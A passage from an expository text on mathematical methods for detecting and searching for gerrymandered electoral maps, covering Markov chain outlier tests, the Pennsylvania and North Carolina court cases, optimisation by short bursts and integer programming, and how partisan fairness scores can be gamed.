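The percentile test also needs a representative sample of neutral maps, and nobody can prove that a sample for a real state is representative. Chikina, Frieze and Pegden (2016), in *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing*, get around this by starting from the suspect map and checking whether its tilt fades as they make small random changes. For Pennsylvania, which they divided into 9,060 precincts, the test goes like this:

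1. Start from the actual map.
2. Pick at random a precinct on the border between two districts and move it into the neighbouring district. If the new map would break a rule on population, contiguity or shape, leave the old one as it is.
3. Score the resulting map.
4. Repeat about a trillion times, and find what fraction of the maps are at least as tilted as the first.

Moving one precinct at a time is a poor way to sample maps, because the program takes so long to get far from where it started. For this test that hardly matters, thanks to a theorem about Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. A probability distribution over maps is stationary if a map drawn from it still has that distribution after one step of the chain. The chain is reversible if, when it starts from such a draw, the sequence of maps is just as likely to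 occur in reverse order. Chikina and colleagues proved that if the starting map is a random draw from a stationary distribution of a reversible chain, then for a run of any fixed length,

chance that the starting map is among the most tilted fraction ε of the maps visited ≤ √(2ε).

If only one map in a million is as tilted as the first, ε is 0.000001 and the bound, √0.000002, gives a p-value of about 0.0014, or 1 in 700.

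In the simplest case, the starting map is the single most tilted of k + 1 maps. Let r be the chance of this for a random start. Now consider a map somewhere in the middle of a run. Because the chain is reversible, the maps before it behave like a second run starting from it. To be the most tilted, it has to be more tilted than every map on both sides. For any given map, the chance of that is at least the square of its chance of being the most tilted when a full run starts from it. Averaged over all maps, this is at least r². The same is true of each of the k + 1 positions, but only one can hold the single most tilted map. So (k + 1) × r² cannot be more than 1, and r is at most 1/√(k + 1). The 2 in the theorem appears because, when the map only has to rank in the top fraction ε, there can be other highly tilted maps on both sides.

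A one-in-a-million map would have a p-value of one in a million if the maps were independent, but successive maps are nearly identical. Chikina and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk around a huge ring of numbered points, moving one place up or down at each step. Over a million steps, the chance that the walk never returns to its starting number or goes below it is about 1 in 2,500, because a walk that drifts upwards early can stay up for a long time. So no theorem that covers all reversible chains can do much better than the square root.

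A chain has mixed when it has run long enough that its current state no longer depends on where it started. Nobody knows how long that takes for a chain like this one, and in Pennsylvania several districts were still in roughly their original places after a trillion steps. The theorem does not require mixing because it does not treat the run as a sample of all valid maps. If the first map is a random draw, so is every later one, and the theorem limits how often a random draw can stand out from the maps around it. The theorem holds even if the chain can never reach some valid maps. However, the test does not measure what a typical map looks like, so it cannot be used to estimate how many seats a party should expect to win.

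The theorem applies to any score the analyst fixes in advance. Chikina and colleagues used two, the mean-median difference and the variance of the Democratic share across districts. They avoided the seat count because moving one precinct rarely changes who wins a district. They also warned against designing a score after seeing the map, because the analyst would then need to correct for all the other scores they might have designed. Their own two scores were simple and already familiar. They tested both scores under four different limits on district shape, and all eight p-values were below 0.0004.

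### How fragile, and how sure?

The p-value from this test combines two things, how unusual the map is and how sure one can be about it. Chikina, Frieze and colleagues (2019), in *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests*, separate them. Every valid map has some chance of ranking in the most tilted fraction ε of a random run that starts from it, and this chance can serve as a measure of the map's fragility. They call a map an (ε, α)-outlier if its fragility is in the top fraction α of all valid maps, weighted by their probability under the stationary distribution. That is a fixed fact about the map, and α expresses how unusual it is. If a map is not an (ε, α)-outlier, then

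chance that it ranks in the top fraction ε on all of m separate runs ≤ (2ε/α)^(m/2).

Suppose a map ranks in the top one-millionth in each of four runs, and take α to be one in a thousand. Then 2ε/α is 0.002, and the bound is 0.002², or four in a million. An analyst could say with great confidence that the map is more fragile than 99.9% of valid maps. Further runs would make this conclusion more certain without making the map look any more unusual. Repeating the original test does not help in the same way, because it assumes the map itself was a random draw, and the extra runs all start from that same draw.

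The analyst still can't freely choose both ε and α after seeing the results. One safe rule is to take ε from the run in which the map stood out least.

The 2019 paper also discusses an older test, published by Besag and Clifford in 1989, with a much better bound. It uses two runs from the same map, with a fixed total length but a random split between them, so that the map is equally likely to be at any point of one long run. The bound is then ε, so a randomly drawn map has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking among the most extreme millionth of the maps in the run. Chikina and colleagues recommend this test for anyone who only wants the strongest evidence against a random draw. For public policy they prefer a test that is easier to interpret, and a judge might well question the purpose of the random split.

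### Pennsylvania and North Carolina

In 2012, Democratic candidates for Congress won 50.2% of the vote in Pennsylvania and Republicans 48.8%, yet Republicans took 13 of the 18 seats. Pegden and two other researchers published their analysis of the map in a journal in January 2017, and the challengers' lawyers first contacted Pegden that April. Pegden had therefore chosen the method and the mean-median difference before having a client who might influence those choices.

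For the trial, Pegden made eight runs with different rules. Some kept whole every county that the actual map had kept whole. Some froze District 2, in case the legislature had drawn it to comply with the Voting Rights Act. Pegden set the limits on shape just loose enough to admit the actual map, so that the comparison maps could also have contorted districts. In a run with both the county rule and District 2 frozen, only 97 of every 100 billion maps had a mean-median difference as large as the actual map's, which gave a p-value of about 0.000045. Across the runs, the difference fell from around 6 points to around 2. In one run it fell at the first move and did not return to its original level in about a trillion steps.

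Wendy Tam Cho, an expert for the other side, pointed to Pegden's claim that the map was an outlier "among the set of all possible districtings". A trillion small steps from one map cover very little of that set. The theorem supports a conclusion about the whole set, but a narrower one than the phrase implies. Judge Kevin Brobson asked whether failing the test meant being as partisan as the current map. Pegden replied that it meant, more precisely, having a partisan tilt that evaporates so dramatically. The figure of 0.000045 is therefore a limit on how often a random map would have such a fragile tilt, not on how often it would have such a large one.

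On January 22, 2018, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that the map "clearly, plainly and palpably" violated the state's constitution, as recorded in Ballotpedia's *League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania v. the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*. Pegden also tested the replacement proposed by the legislative leaders and found it more tilted than 99.99998% of the maps in a run of 68 billion steps. Under the theorem, this corresponds to odds of √0.0000004, or about 1 in 1,600, rather than the one in five million that the percentage suggests. That is still strong evidence. In a separate analysis, *Outlier analysis for Pennsylvania congressional redistricting*, Duchin (2018) also called the replacement an extreme outlier and found nothing unusual about the governor's alternative.

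The challengers proposed Map A, one of Chen's 500 neutral maps. Its mean-median difference was just under 2 points in the Republicans' favour and hardly moved when Pegden made small random changes to the map. The 2011 map's difference had dropped from 6 points to about the same level. These results suggest that about 2 of the 6 points came from where Pennsylvanians live and the other 4 from how the mapmakers drew the lines. This split is rough because Pegden's chain had not mixed.

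Pegden also used the method in court in North Carolina, where state courts require mapmakers to sort the counties into groups and draw districts separately within each one. The state Senate map has 29 of these groups, so a statewide map combines 29 independent maps. Chikina and colleagues developed versions of their theorems that use this independence to get much stronger bounds.

In 2022, North Carolina legislators proposed a replacement congressional map, and the plaintiffs objected that it was far from symmetric between the parties. The Harper Plaintiffs (2022) argued that if the legislators had picked 20 maps at random from an ensemble by the mathematician Jonathan Mattingly, they would have had a 99.998% chance of finding a more symmetric one. That chance implies that about 42% of the maps in the ensemble were more symmetric, because 1 − 0.58^20 is about 0.99998. The legislators' map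 was therefore close to the middle of the ensemble on this measure, not an extreme outlier. The figure does support the plaintiffs' argument that the state's geography did not force the asymmetry.

### Picking a favourite from neutral maps

The same arithmetic can help a mapmaker. Suppose 7 in 10,000 neutral maps have some property that a party wants, such as an extra safe seat. The chance that 1,000 draws include at least one of them is

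1 − 0.9993^1000 ≈ 50%.

The party can keep that map, throw away the other 999 and truthfully say that a program with no party data drew it. Three of Chen's 500 maps gave Republicans 11 seats by the later votes, so legislators using Chen's program could have found a neutral map that suited them well. The challengers also chose from the 500 maps. They picked number 15, which became Map A, and told the court that it stood out for keeping communities together. It gave each party nine seats, as most of the others did, so there is no sign that they chose it for its partisan effect.

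A percentile test would flag a map so extreme that only 7 in 10,000 random maps match it, but a mapmaker who accepts a smaller advantage can avoid detection. For example, they could draw 20 random maps and keep the best one. On average, that map would fall at about the 95th percentile, and maps that extreme are far too common to prove deliberate selection. The only way to detect this is to learn how many maps the mapmaker drew and why they kept this one.

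Selection weakens the random-change test as well, because the theorem assumes a single random draw. If someone draws n maps and keeps a favourite, the bound rises to n × √(2ε). With 1,000 draws and an ε of one in a million, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. But with the same number of draws, the p-value for Pennsylvania's 2011 map rises only from 0.000045 to 0.045, so picking from 1,000 neutral maps is unlikely to explain it.

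### What else the tests miss

Even a very small p-value does not prove intent. Both tests can make it implausible that a map was a random draw from a certain set, but no legislature draws maps at random. The tilt may be a side effect of protecting incumbents of both parties, or of keeping together communities that the program's rules did not cover. Analysts can rule out such explanations one by one by adding rules, as Pegden did with counties and District 2. The challengers' brief went too far in declaring that Pegden had shown "with mathematical certainty" that the replacement map was an intentional gerrymander. The mathematics made a random draw very unlikely, but the conclusion about intent also depended on a judgement that there was no good innocent explanation.

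Passing the tests proves even less. The invented map that gives party A all five seats with 55% of the vote has a mean-median difference of zero, so a test that uses this score would find no tilt for random changes to reduce. A run may also be too short to reveal a tilt that a longer run would find. And a mapmaker who knows about the random-change test could look for a tilted map whose neighbours are almost equally tilted. Small changes would then make little difference to the tilt, so it would appear to come from geography.

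### Objections from the courts

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court welcomed simulations and, according to the challengers' brief, called Chen's a powerful tool. The U.S. Supreme Court has been less receptive. Its majority in *Rucho* objected that baselines depend on contestable criteria, and Chief Justice Roberts criticised simulations again in *Allen v. Milligan* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2023), where Alabama relied on them to defend its congressional map. A lower court had blocked the map, which had one majority-Black district, as a likely violation of Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Willamette Law Online's *Allen v. Milligan* (2023) explains that Alabama wanted courts to judge its map against computer-drawn maps that ignored race. Challengers would then have to show that the state's map departed from an average plan drawn without regard to race, according to Democracy Docket's *Breaking Down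 the Supreme Court's Voting Rights Act Decision Out of Alabama*.

The Court refused, and Roberts reasoned that the Act tells courts to consider all the circumstances, which they could not do if they looked only at computer-generated maps (NCSL's *Legal Update Allen v. Milligan*). In dissent, Justice Thomas repeated an earlier judge's question, "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" He argued that a vote dilution claim makes no sense without a race-neutral standard of comparison, and that the majority had none.

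A neutral baseline is suited to testing whether somebody manipulated the lines, but Alabama wanted to use it to test whether the lines left Black voters with too little power. Election Law Blog's *Here are some early thoughts on today's historic and unexpected decision* defends Roberts's scepticism in this case because Section 2 already has a benchmark: the alternative maps that challengers must produce to show that another district is possible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The US Supreme Court Upholds the Voting Rights Act, and Election Science* adds that a program blind to race is not necessarily neutral about race. Magleby and Mosesson's neutral maps support this point, since they tended to have fewer majority-minority districts than the maps in force.

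*Alexander v. South Carolina NAACP* (2024) was about motive. The challengers said the legislature had sorted voters by race, and a baseline drawn without racial data is well suited to testing that claim. The Court faulted Imai's baseline for not keeping District 1 safe for Republicans. Stephanopoulos and Chen (2023) had filed a brief with the Court about computational redistricting in cases of this kind.

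An analyst can meet the Court's objection by adding the missing goal as a rule. The program would still ignore race but would accept only maps in which District 1 is about as Republican as the legislature wanted. If the actual map still had an unusual racial makeup, partisanship alone would not explain it. But if legislators can announce their goals after the lawsuit begins, they can abuse this remedy by adding rules until few maps other than their own satisfy every rule. Their map will then no longer look unusual.

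## Searching for the most extreme map

A mapmaker who wants to win as many seats as possible needs maps that a neutral sampler almost never draws. So does a researcher who wants to know how many seats such a mapmaker could win.

Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020), in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*, illustrate how rare these maps are. They counted majority-Black districts, where more than half of the voting-age population is Black, in maps of Louisiana's 105-seat House of Representatives. They ran recombination ten times, for 100,000 steps each, with no preference for such districts. A typical map had about 13, and the highest count in each run was between 18 and 21. The map in force had 28, more than any of the roughly one million random maps.

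Sampling for longer would hardly help. The counts roughly follow a bell curve, whose tails thin out very quickly. Their mean is 13 and their standard deviation is 2, so a map with 28 majority-Black districts would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws. A percentile test that ignored the Voting Rights Act would flag Louisiana's map as an extreme outlier, even though complying with the Act was a lawful reason to draw so many majority-Black districts.

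### Why no program can promise the best map

Probably no fast method can find the best map in every case. Dippel, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2023), in *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs*, proved that finding the map on which a party wins the most districts is NP-hard, even with only two parties and a planar graph, meaning one that can be drawn on a flat page without crossing edges. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

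Other goals are no easier. *Drawing Competitive Districts in Redistricting* (2024) proves that maximising the number of competitive districts is NP-hard even when a state has only two districts. *On partisan bias in redistricting* (2019) reports that even getting within a fixed factor of the best possible efficiency gap is NP-hard. *Fair redistricting is hard* (2018) describes cases where finding a legal map is easy but finding one that is also fair is NP-hard.

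These results concern the worst case. The proofs use artificial states, such as a grid with only three rows, and real states may be easier. Dippel and colleagues also give an exact method for graphs with few layers, where each layer is the outer ring of precincts left after removing the previous layers. The method runs in polynomial time, which usually counts as fast, but for a graph with four layers, their upper bound on the running time grows at least as fast as the 29th power of the number of precincts. For 5,000 precincts, that is more than 10^100 steps.

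### Climbing towards a better score

In practice, people settle for good maps. Most searches start from a valid map, change it a little at a time and check the score after each change.

Hill climbing keeps a change only if it improves the score. It stops at a local optimum, a map that no single change can improve, even though much better maps may exist. For example, creating another majority-Black district may require first breaking up an existing one, which hill climbing rejects because it lowers the score. The usual remedy is to run the search from many different starting maps and keep the best result.

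In the version of the weighted walk that Cannon and colleagues tested, the program always accepts a map that is at least as good as the current one and accepts a worse map with probability q. If q is 1, this is ordinary neutral sampling, and if q is very small, it is close to hill climbing. They tried q values of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. With a smaller q, the program would reject so many proposals that it would stay on the same map for long periods.

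Simulated annealing changes the odds as the search goes on. The usual rule is

chance of accepting a worse map = e^(−d/T),

where d is how much worse the map is and T is a number called the temperature. If a map costs the party one seat, the program accepts it 37% of the time when T = 1 but less than 1% of the time when T = 0.2. The temperature starts high, so the search can roam widely, and then falls until the search is practically hill climbing.

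Becker and Solomon tried such methods on Iowa, which builds its four congressional districts out of 99 whole counties. Even this small problem has an estimated 10^24 possible maps. They looked for the map with the fewest cut edges among those with district populations within 5% of equal. Hill climbing got stuck within a few hundred steps, and annealing eventually did better. They also tried an evolutionary method, which combines pairs of maps to make new ones, but no run of any method reached the true minimum of 29 cut edges. The runs were short and untuned, so they are a poor guide to which method is best.

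### Short bursts

Short bursts alternate between neutral sampling and selection. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Start from any valid map.
2. Take a small number of recombination steps, typically about ten, accepting every valid map whatever its score.
3. Look back over the maps in this burst, including the one it started from, and pick the one with the best score. If several are tied, pick the latest.
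4. Start the next burst from that map, and repeat as many times as desired.

The score never falls from one burst to the next, because the map that starts a burst is also a candidate to start the next one. Within a burst, the score can fall and recover, so the search can get past small drops that would stop a hill-climbing algorithm. When several maps tie for the best score, picking the latest one keeps the search moving even if the score doesn't improve.

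Cannon and colleagues used simpler models to study why short bursts work. Suppose the score goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability. A burst of two steps can go four equally likely ways, with highest points 2, 1, 0 and 0 above the start, so the average gain is 0.75. A weighted walk that goes up about 69% of the time climbs just as fast, and they prove that short bursts have no advantage over weighted walks in this setting. Short bursts do have an advantage when higher scores are increasingly rare, as they are in Louisiana. In a model with this feature, the shortest bursts work best. Longer bursts help if the search has to pass through a bottleneck, where only a few maps connect one region of good maps to another.

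In Louisiana, each method ran ten times for 100,000 steps. Every run with bursts of 2, 5, 10 or 25 steps beat every weighted walk, and the best run found a map with 33 majority-Black districts, two more than would match the Black share of the voting-age population. On average, the weighted walks did not reach the 28 in the actual map. The difference between the methods appeared within about 10,000 steps. Bursts of ten steps did best, though lengths from 5 to 25 worked about as well, perhaps because of small bottlenecks among Louisiana's maps.

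The result depends heavily on what the program counts. In searches for the 150-seat Texas House, the most Black-majority districts found in any map was 6, and the most Hispanic-majority districts was 48. When the program counted districts where people of colour together were a majority, the highest total was 94.

Such searches could help plaintiffs in voting rights cases find the alternative maps they had to produce. The same algorithm can look for a partisan gerrymander. Cannon and colleagues acknowledge this but are confident that a neutral baseline would expose the extreme maps an optimiser finds. Their confidence is reasonable if the test counts seats, but much less so if the test uses a fairness score that the search also had to satisfy, as in the searches by Ratliff and colleagues.

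### Integer programming

Integer programming describes the problem as a set of equations and inequalities whose unknowns are whole numbers. Iowa has 99 counties and 4 districts, so there are 99 × 4 = 396 unknowns for the assignment of counties to districts, each equal to 1 if the county is in the district and 0 otherwise. Other unknowns record which edges are cut. One set of equations puts each county in exactly one district, and a set of inequalities keeps the district populations nearly equal.

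Solvers for such a program often begin with an easier version that allows fractions, so that a county can be 30% in one district and 70% in another. The best score for the easier version is a limit that no real map can beat. The solver then splits the possible maps into groups by fixing some of the unknowns at whole numbers, computes a limit for each group, and discards any group whose limit is worse than the best map found so far. When no groups are left, no map can beat the best one found. This is how Becker and Solomon know that 29 cut edges is Iowa's minimum at a 5% tolerance. At tolerances between 10% and 20%, their solver showed only that the minimum is between 27 and 29.

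Short bursts and annealing cannot provide such a limit. In *Optimizing Representation in Redistricting*, Fravel, Hildebrand and colleagues (2023) computed limits on how many Black representatives a state could expect to elect. In their basic model for southern states, a district's chance of electing a Black representative rises smoothly with the Black share of its voting-age population, with no sharp threshold at 50%. The chance reaches 50% when that share is about 41%. To keep the problem manageable, they built districts from whole counties and relaxed the population rule, so their maps are mathematical results that a state could not adopt.

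Integer programming can also help on a larger scale if one gives up the guarantee. Brous and Shmoys (2025), in *Optimizing Districting Plans to Maximize Majority-Minority Districts via IPs and Local Search*, repeatedly split a state into smaller regions to produce a large stock of possible districts. An integer program then picks a set of districts that fit together and include as many majority-minority districts as possible. A second procedure uses another integer program to redraw four neighbouring districts at a time, keeping the result only if it adds a majority-minority district.

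They compared their methods with short bursts on the four states that Cannon and colleagues had studied. On average, their methods did as well or better in every state except New Mexico, where only their best run matched short bursts. With 2020 census data for Louisiana, one of their maps had 55 districts where people of colour were a majority, more than any of their short-burst runs found. Redrawing four districts at a time then added four more such districts. For Louisiana, each stage took about half an hour or less on a laptop.

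Brous and Shmoys also ran short bursts on the 2020 Louisiana data for 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, and the best counts rose by only 6.5% on average. Integer programming found better maps, which shows that the counts levelled off because of a limit of short bursts. Anyone who had used only short bursts might have concluded that the maximum was near.

### What a found map proves

A search that finds an extreme map proves that such a map exists. Anyone can check the map's populations, contiguity and score without having to trust the search. But the search shows only that the map meets the rules in the program. The Louisiana searches let district populations differ from the average by up to 4.5% and set only a loose limit on shape. Under Louisiana's guidelines, mapmakers should also respect existing political boundaries where practicable, and the map with 33 majority-Black districts may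 not do so.

A search that fails to find a more extreme map does little to show that none exists. In *Little House (Seat) on the Prairie*, Borodin, Lev and colleagues ran 60 annealing searches in parallel for 24 hours, and progress stopped well before the end. They compared the results with maps that analysts at the news site FiveThirtyEight had drawn by hand for each party in five states. The goal was to maximize the number of districts where the party had at least an 82% chance of winning. The searches matched the analysts in seven of the ten comparisons and beat them in two, though one of those wins is doubtful because the data lacked many absentee votes. In the tenth, for Democrats in North Carolina, the analysts' map had eight such districts and the best map from the searches had seven.

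*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (Cannon and Rosenman, 2026) examines how proposed reforms to the Los Angeles City Council, such as a larger council, would affect different groups of voters. In most neutral maps of the council's 15 districts, three to six districts had a White majority among people who voted in the 2022 general election. The researchers then used short bursts to look for the highest and lowest possible numbers of majority-White districts. For each target and council size, they did two runs of 30,000 bursts, with ten steps per burst. They found maps with no majority-White districts and maps with ten.

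So a commission determined to favour White voters could give them a majority in at least ten districts, and perhaps eleven. Cannon and Rosenman acknowledge in their supplement that they cannot guarantee they found the true maximum or minimum. They are less careful about three-member districts with ranked voting, where a quarter of the vote is enough to win a seat. They conclude that it would be "impossible" to shut out residents of multifamily housing completely under that system, but their evidence is only that the search found no map that did so. Their claim that single-member districts can shut these residents out, on councils of up to 39 members, is much firmer because they have maps that do it.

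### How far compactness rules restrain a search

Borodin and colleagues tested how well compactness rules prevent gerrymanders in Pennsylvania, North Carolina and Wisconsin. They measured compactness with the Polsby–Popper score, which compares a district's area with that of a circle of the same perimeter:

Polsby–Popper score = 4π × area / perimeter².

A circle scores 1 for compactness, a square scores 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide scores 0.26. For each possible number of seats, the researchers looked for the most compact map that gave the party that many.

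In North Carolina, Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential vote by 49.8% to 46.2%, and Republicans led in 10 of the 13 congressional districts under the existing map. The search found one map in which Republicans led in all 13 districts and another in which Democrats led in 11. Both were more compact than the existing map, so a rule requiring new maps to be at least as compact would have allowed Republicans to lead in as few as 2 districts or as many as 13.

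A stricter compactness rule reduces what either party can gain, but it has little effect unless it requires far more compactness than the actual maps had, often close to the highest level the search could reach. Even then it is not neutral between the parties. In Pennsylvania, Republicans could gain more than Democrats at every level of compactness, by an average of about 11 percentage points of seat share. Borodin and colleagues attribute this to where each party's voters live.

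The finding that ordinary compactness rules allow extreme maps is solid, because the searches produced such maps. It is less certain that very strict rules limit gerrymandering, since a better search might find compact maps that give a party more seats. Stephanopoulos had found that compactness and partisan fairness were almost unrelated among neutral maps. The searches suggest that the two begin to conflict seriously only when a map has to be nearly as compact as possible.

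A map that gives one party every seat may not be secure. With about 52% of the statewide two-party vote, Republicans would win North Carolina's 13 districts by an average of only about four points, so later shifts in voting could change who wins some of them.

### A nationwide search for safe seats

Kenny and colleagues used short bursts and other search programs to draw the optimised maps in their study of *Callais*. To avoid very thin margins, they counted a seat as safe only if the party had won at least 53% of the two-party vote there in the 2024 presidential election. In each state, they drew maps to favour the party that controlled the legislature, if it also held the governorship or could override a veto. Where control of the legislature was split, they favoured the governor's party.

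They ran the search more than two dozen times per state so that the runs would not all end at similar local optima. They also included some hand-drawn gerrymanders published on Dave's Redistricting App. They used language models only for support. Claude Opus 4.8 helped write code for running the simulations on a computing cluster, and GPT-5.5 helped with the plots.

Kenny and colleagues estimate a loss of 13.1 minority-opportunity districts relative to their baseline of neutral maps drawn without regard to race, and about 15.0 relative to existing levels. They describe the second loss as roughly half of the total, but this does not fit a table in their appendix, which lists 146 Democratic-leaning districts with a minority share above 35% under the 2024 maps and 137 under the optimised ones. The main analysis may use a narrower definition, so the estimated losses are safer to quote than the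 proportion.

They also estimate that competitive seats would fall by 24.0, without giving a baseline in the same sentence. In an appendix table, the number of districts where Democrats had between 45% and 55% of the vote falls from 91 under the 2024 maps to 59. Districts where either party had more than 63% fall from 188 to 130, and those where the leading party had between 53% and 63% rise from 190 to 283. The optimised maps make more districts fairly safe by moving surplus voters into them from landslide districts.

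If both parties used all their opportunities, their gains would nearly cancel out nationally. Republicans would come out slightly ahead, by less than the 1.1 seats they would gain if states drew neutral maps without the old protections of the Voting Rights Act. In the table, Republicans would lead in 226 of the 435 districts if every state with something to gain redrew its map. They would lead in 239 if obstacles such as state constitutions kept Arizona, Colorado, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington from redrawing theirs.

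Kenny and colleagues present the optimised maps as possibilities rather than forecasts. Legislators may worry about lawsuits, angry constituents or their own party's incumbents, and the study cites Indiana and South Carolina as signs that some Republican states may decline to go further. Other legislatures might accept thinner margins than 53% to win more seats. The study also cannot show whether minority voters would elect their preferred candidate in each opportunity district, since that candidate might lose the primary.

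The searches scored maps only by their number of safe seats, so the loss of minority-opportunity districts is a by-product. In Mississippi, according to the study, a gerrymander would probably create four safe Republican seats in districts where 40% to 50% of the voting-age population belongs to a minority. In Nevada, the optimised Republican map replaces three minority-opportunity districts with a single majority-minority one. Other maps might give a party as many safe seats while keeping more minority-opportunity districts, but the searches would not favour them.

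## Checking whether a score can be gamed

A short-burst search can look for the map that gives a party the most seats while also keeping a fairness score within set limits. This offers a direct way to check whether the score works as a rule:

1. Choose a score, a set of past votes and a range of acceptable values.
2. Search for the map that gives one party the most seats, rejecting every map whose score falls outside the range.
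3. Run the same search without the limit on the score.
4. Compare the two seat totals, then repeat the exercise for the other party.

If the seat totals are equal, a mapmaker can obey the rule without giving up any seats. The smaller the difference, the less the score restrains mapmakers. Ratliff and colleagues, who carried out the largest check of this kind, compare it to ethical hacking and doubt that gerrymanderers need it to learn how to game a score.

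### Four scores on 18 maps

The researchers studied Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas, which differ in how each party's voters are spread out. In each state they searched for congressional maps and maps for both chambers of the legislature, for a total of 18 kinds of map. They used votes from one past statewide election in each state. District populations could differ from the ideal by up to 5% in congressional maps and 12% in legislative ones. For each party, kind of map and limit, they planned ten runs of 5,000 steps, with each run divided into bursts of ten steps.

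Three of the four scores were the efficiency gap, the mean-median difference and the declination. The other came from the GEO metric, short for Geography and Election Outcome. It counts how many more districts a party could make competitive if neighbouring districts traded plausible amounts of vote share. A high count means that the party could do much better under a slightly different map. To get a single number, Ratliff and colleagues used

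GEO ratio = (B's count − A's count) / number of districts.

The limits were 8% in either direction for the efficiency gap and the mean-median difference, which can range from −50% to 50%. The equivalent limit was 0.16 for the declination and the GEO ratio, which can range from −1 to 1. The table gives the most seats the searches found for each party on four of the maps.

| Map and party | No limit | Efficiency gap | Declination | GEO ratio | Mean-median |
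|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Congress (36 seats), Democrats | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Texas, Congress, Republicans | 34 | 30 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Michigan, Congress (13 seats), Democrats | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Michigan, Congress, Republicans | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Michigan, lower house (110 seats), Democrats | 59 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| Michigan, lower house, Republicans | 78 | 65 | 62 | 69 | 78 |
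| Pennsylvania, lower house (203 seats), Democrats | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Pennsylvania, lower house, Republicans | 145 | 123 | 120 | 130 | 145 |

The Texas search for Democratic seats started from a congressional map with 7 Democratic seats and reached 16 with no limit. The efficiency gap limit held it to 13, which cut the gain by a third. Across both parties' searches, Republicans could get from 20 to 34 seats with no limit, depending on who drew the map, and from 23 to 30 with the efficiency gap limit. The mean-median limit did not narrow the original 14-seat range.

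That was typical of the mean-median difference. Its limit lowered the number of seats found in only one of the 36 combinations of map and party. The exception was the search for Democratic seats in Pennsylvania's congressional map, which found 10 instead of 11. The limit excluded very little. Even without any limits, every map the Texas search found for the Democrats had an acceptable mean-median difference.

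The other scores did restrain the searches. The efficiency gap limit lowered the seat total in 26 of 32 cases, the declination limit in 29 of 34 and the GEO limit in 26 of 36. (Some cases are missing because 5,000 neutral steps had not produced a usable starting map.) The reductions varied widely. In the Texas House, the declination limit lowered the Republican total of 124 seats by 15, and the efficiency gap limit lowered it by one.

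In Pennsylvania's lower house, Democrats could reach their maximum of 98 seats under each of the four limits separately. Ratliff and colleagues also found maps for both the lower house and the state Senate that gave Democrats the maximum and passed all four limits at once. They conclude that requiring several scores does not fully solve the problem.

But these Pennsylvania maps are extreme only in that the search found none better for Democrats. They give the party 48% of the lower house in a state the study classes as leaning to neither side. Geography favours Republicans so strongly there that the best Democratic map is close to even, and someone who wants the parties to have equal chances could reasonably say that it should pass. Better evidence of failure is that the mean-median limit allowed maps that gave Republicans 145 of the 203 seats in the same chamber and 12 of 13 congressional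 seats in Michigan, which also leans to neither party.

### Comparing two incomplete searches

In three cases, a search with a limit found one more seat than the search without it. Democrats reached 60 seats instead of 59 in the Michigan House and 59 instead of 58 in the Texas House, and Republicans reached 42 instead of 41 in the Massachusetts House. The unrestricted search could also have found any map that passes the limit, so it missed the true maximum in these cases. This did not greatly surprise Ratliff and colleagues, who had chosen 5,000 steps because gains in the Louisiana study slowed sharply after that point, though they did not stop.

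Both totals are therefore only the best that a search found, and a difference of one seat means little. The score looks weaker than it is if the unrestricted search falls short, and stronger than it is if the restricted search does. The restricted search is harder because it has to reject more maps. In the Massachusetts House, some restricted searches got stuck so often that only two or three of the ten runs reached full length.

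A lopsided map with a good score proves that a mapmaker can game the score. But a drop in the seat total doesn't prove that the score can't be gamed, because this search, like other searches for extreme maps, can miss maps that exist.

### Why symmetry scores lose track of seats

The failure of the mean-median difference has a mathematical explanation, which also covers the partisan bias score. In *Bounds and Bugs*, Daryl DeFord and Ellen Veomett worked out what values the two scores can take for each combination of votes and seats. Under uniform swing, the partisan bias score has a simple form:

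partisan bias score = (fraction of districts above A's mean − fraction below it) / 2.

A party wins a district by getting more than 50% there, but the score depends on which districts are above the party's mean. If A's mean is 60%, a district where A gets 59% is a comfortable win that nevertheless counts against A in the formula. DeFord and Veomett give two invented elections with ten districts each. In one, A's shares are

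37, 61, 61, 61, 61, 61, 61, 61, 61, 75,

and in the other they are

49, 59, 59, 59, 59, 59, 59, 59, 59, 79.

In both cases, Party A has 60% of the vote and nine of the ten seats. Yet the partisan bias score is +40 points in one, indicating a huge advantage for A, and −40 points in the other, indicating a huge disadvantage.

In general, suppose turnout is equal everywhere, A has a vote share V of more than half, and its seat share S is at least half. Then the partisan bias score can be anywhere between

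(1 − S) × (V − 1/2) / (1 − V) − 1/2 and S − 1/2.

A's score has an upper limit because every district that A loses is below A's mean, so at most a fraction S of the districts can be above it. The lower limit is troubling because it rises as A loses seats. With 60% of the vote and 90% of the seats, A's score can be as low as −47.5 points, but with the same vote and only half of the seats, it can't go below −37.5.

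The same analysis shows that a party with between 50% and 75% of the vote can hold any share of the seats, from half to all of them, under a map with a perfect score of zero on both the mean-median difference and partisan bias.

Real voters might not be arranged so conveniently, so DeFord and Veomett also ran short-burst searches on the same six states. On all 18 maps, both scores covered similar ranges regardless of how many seats the party had won. In Oklahoma's congressional maps, the average scores even suggested a smaller advantage for a party as it gained seats. Ratliff and colleagues found the same in Texas, where maps with a mean-median difference of about −0.3 points gave Democrats from 8 to 16 seats. Even a much tighter limit on that score would therefore have allowed the most extreme map.

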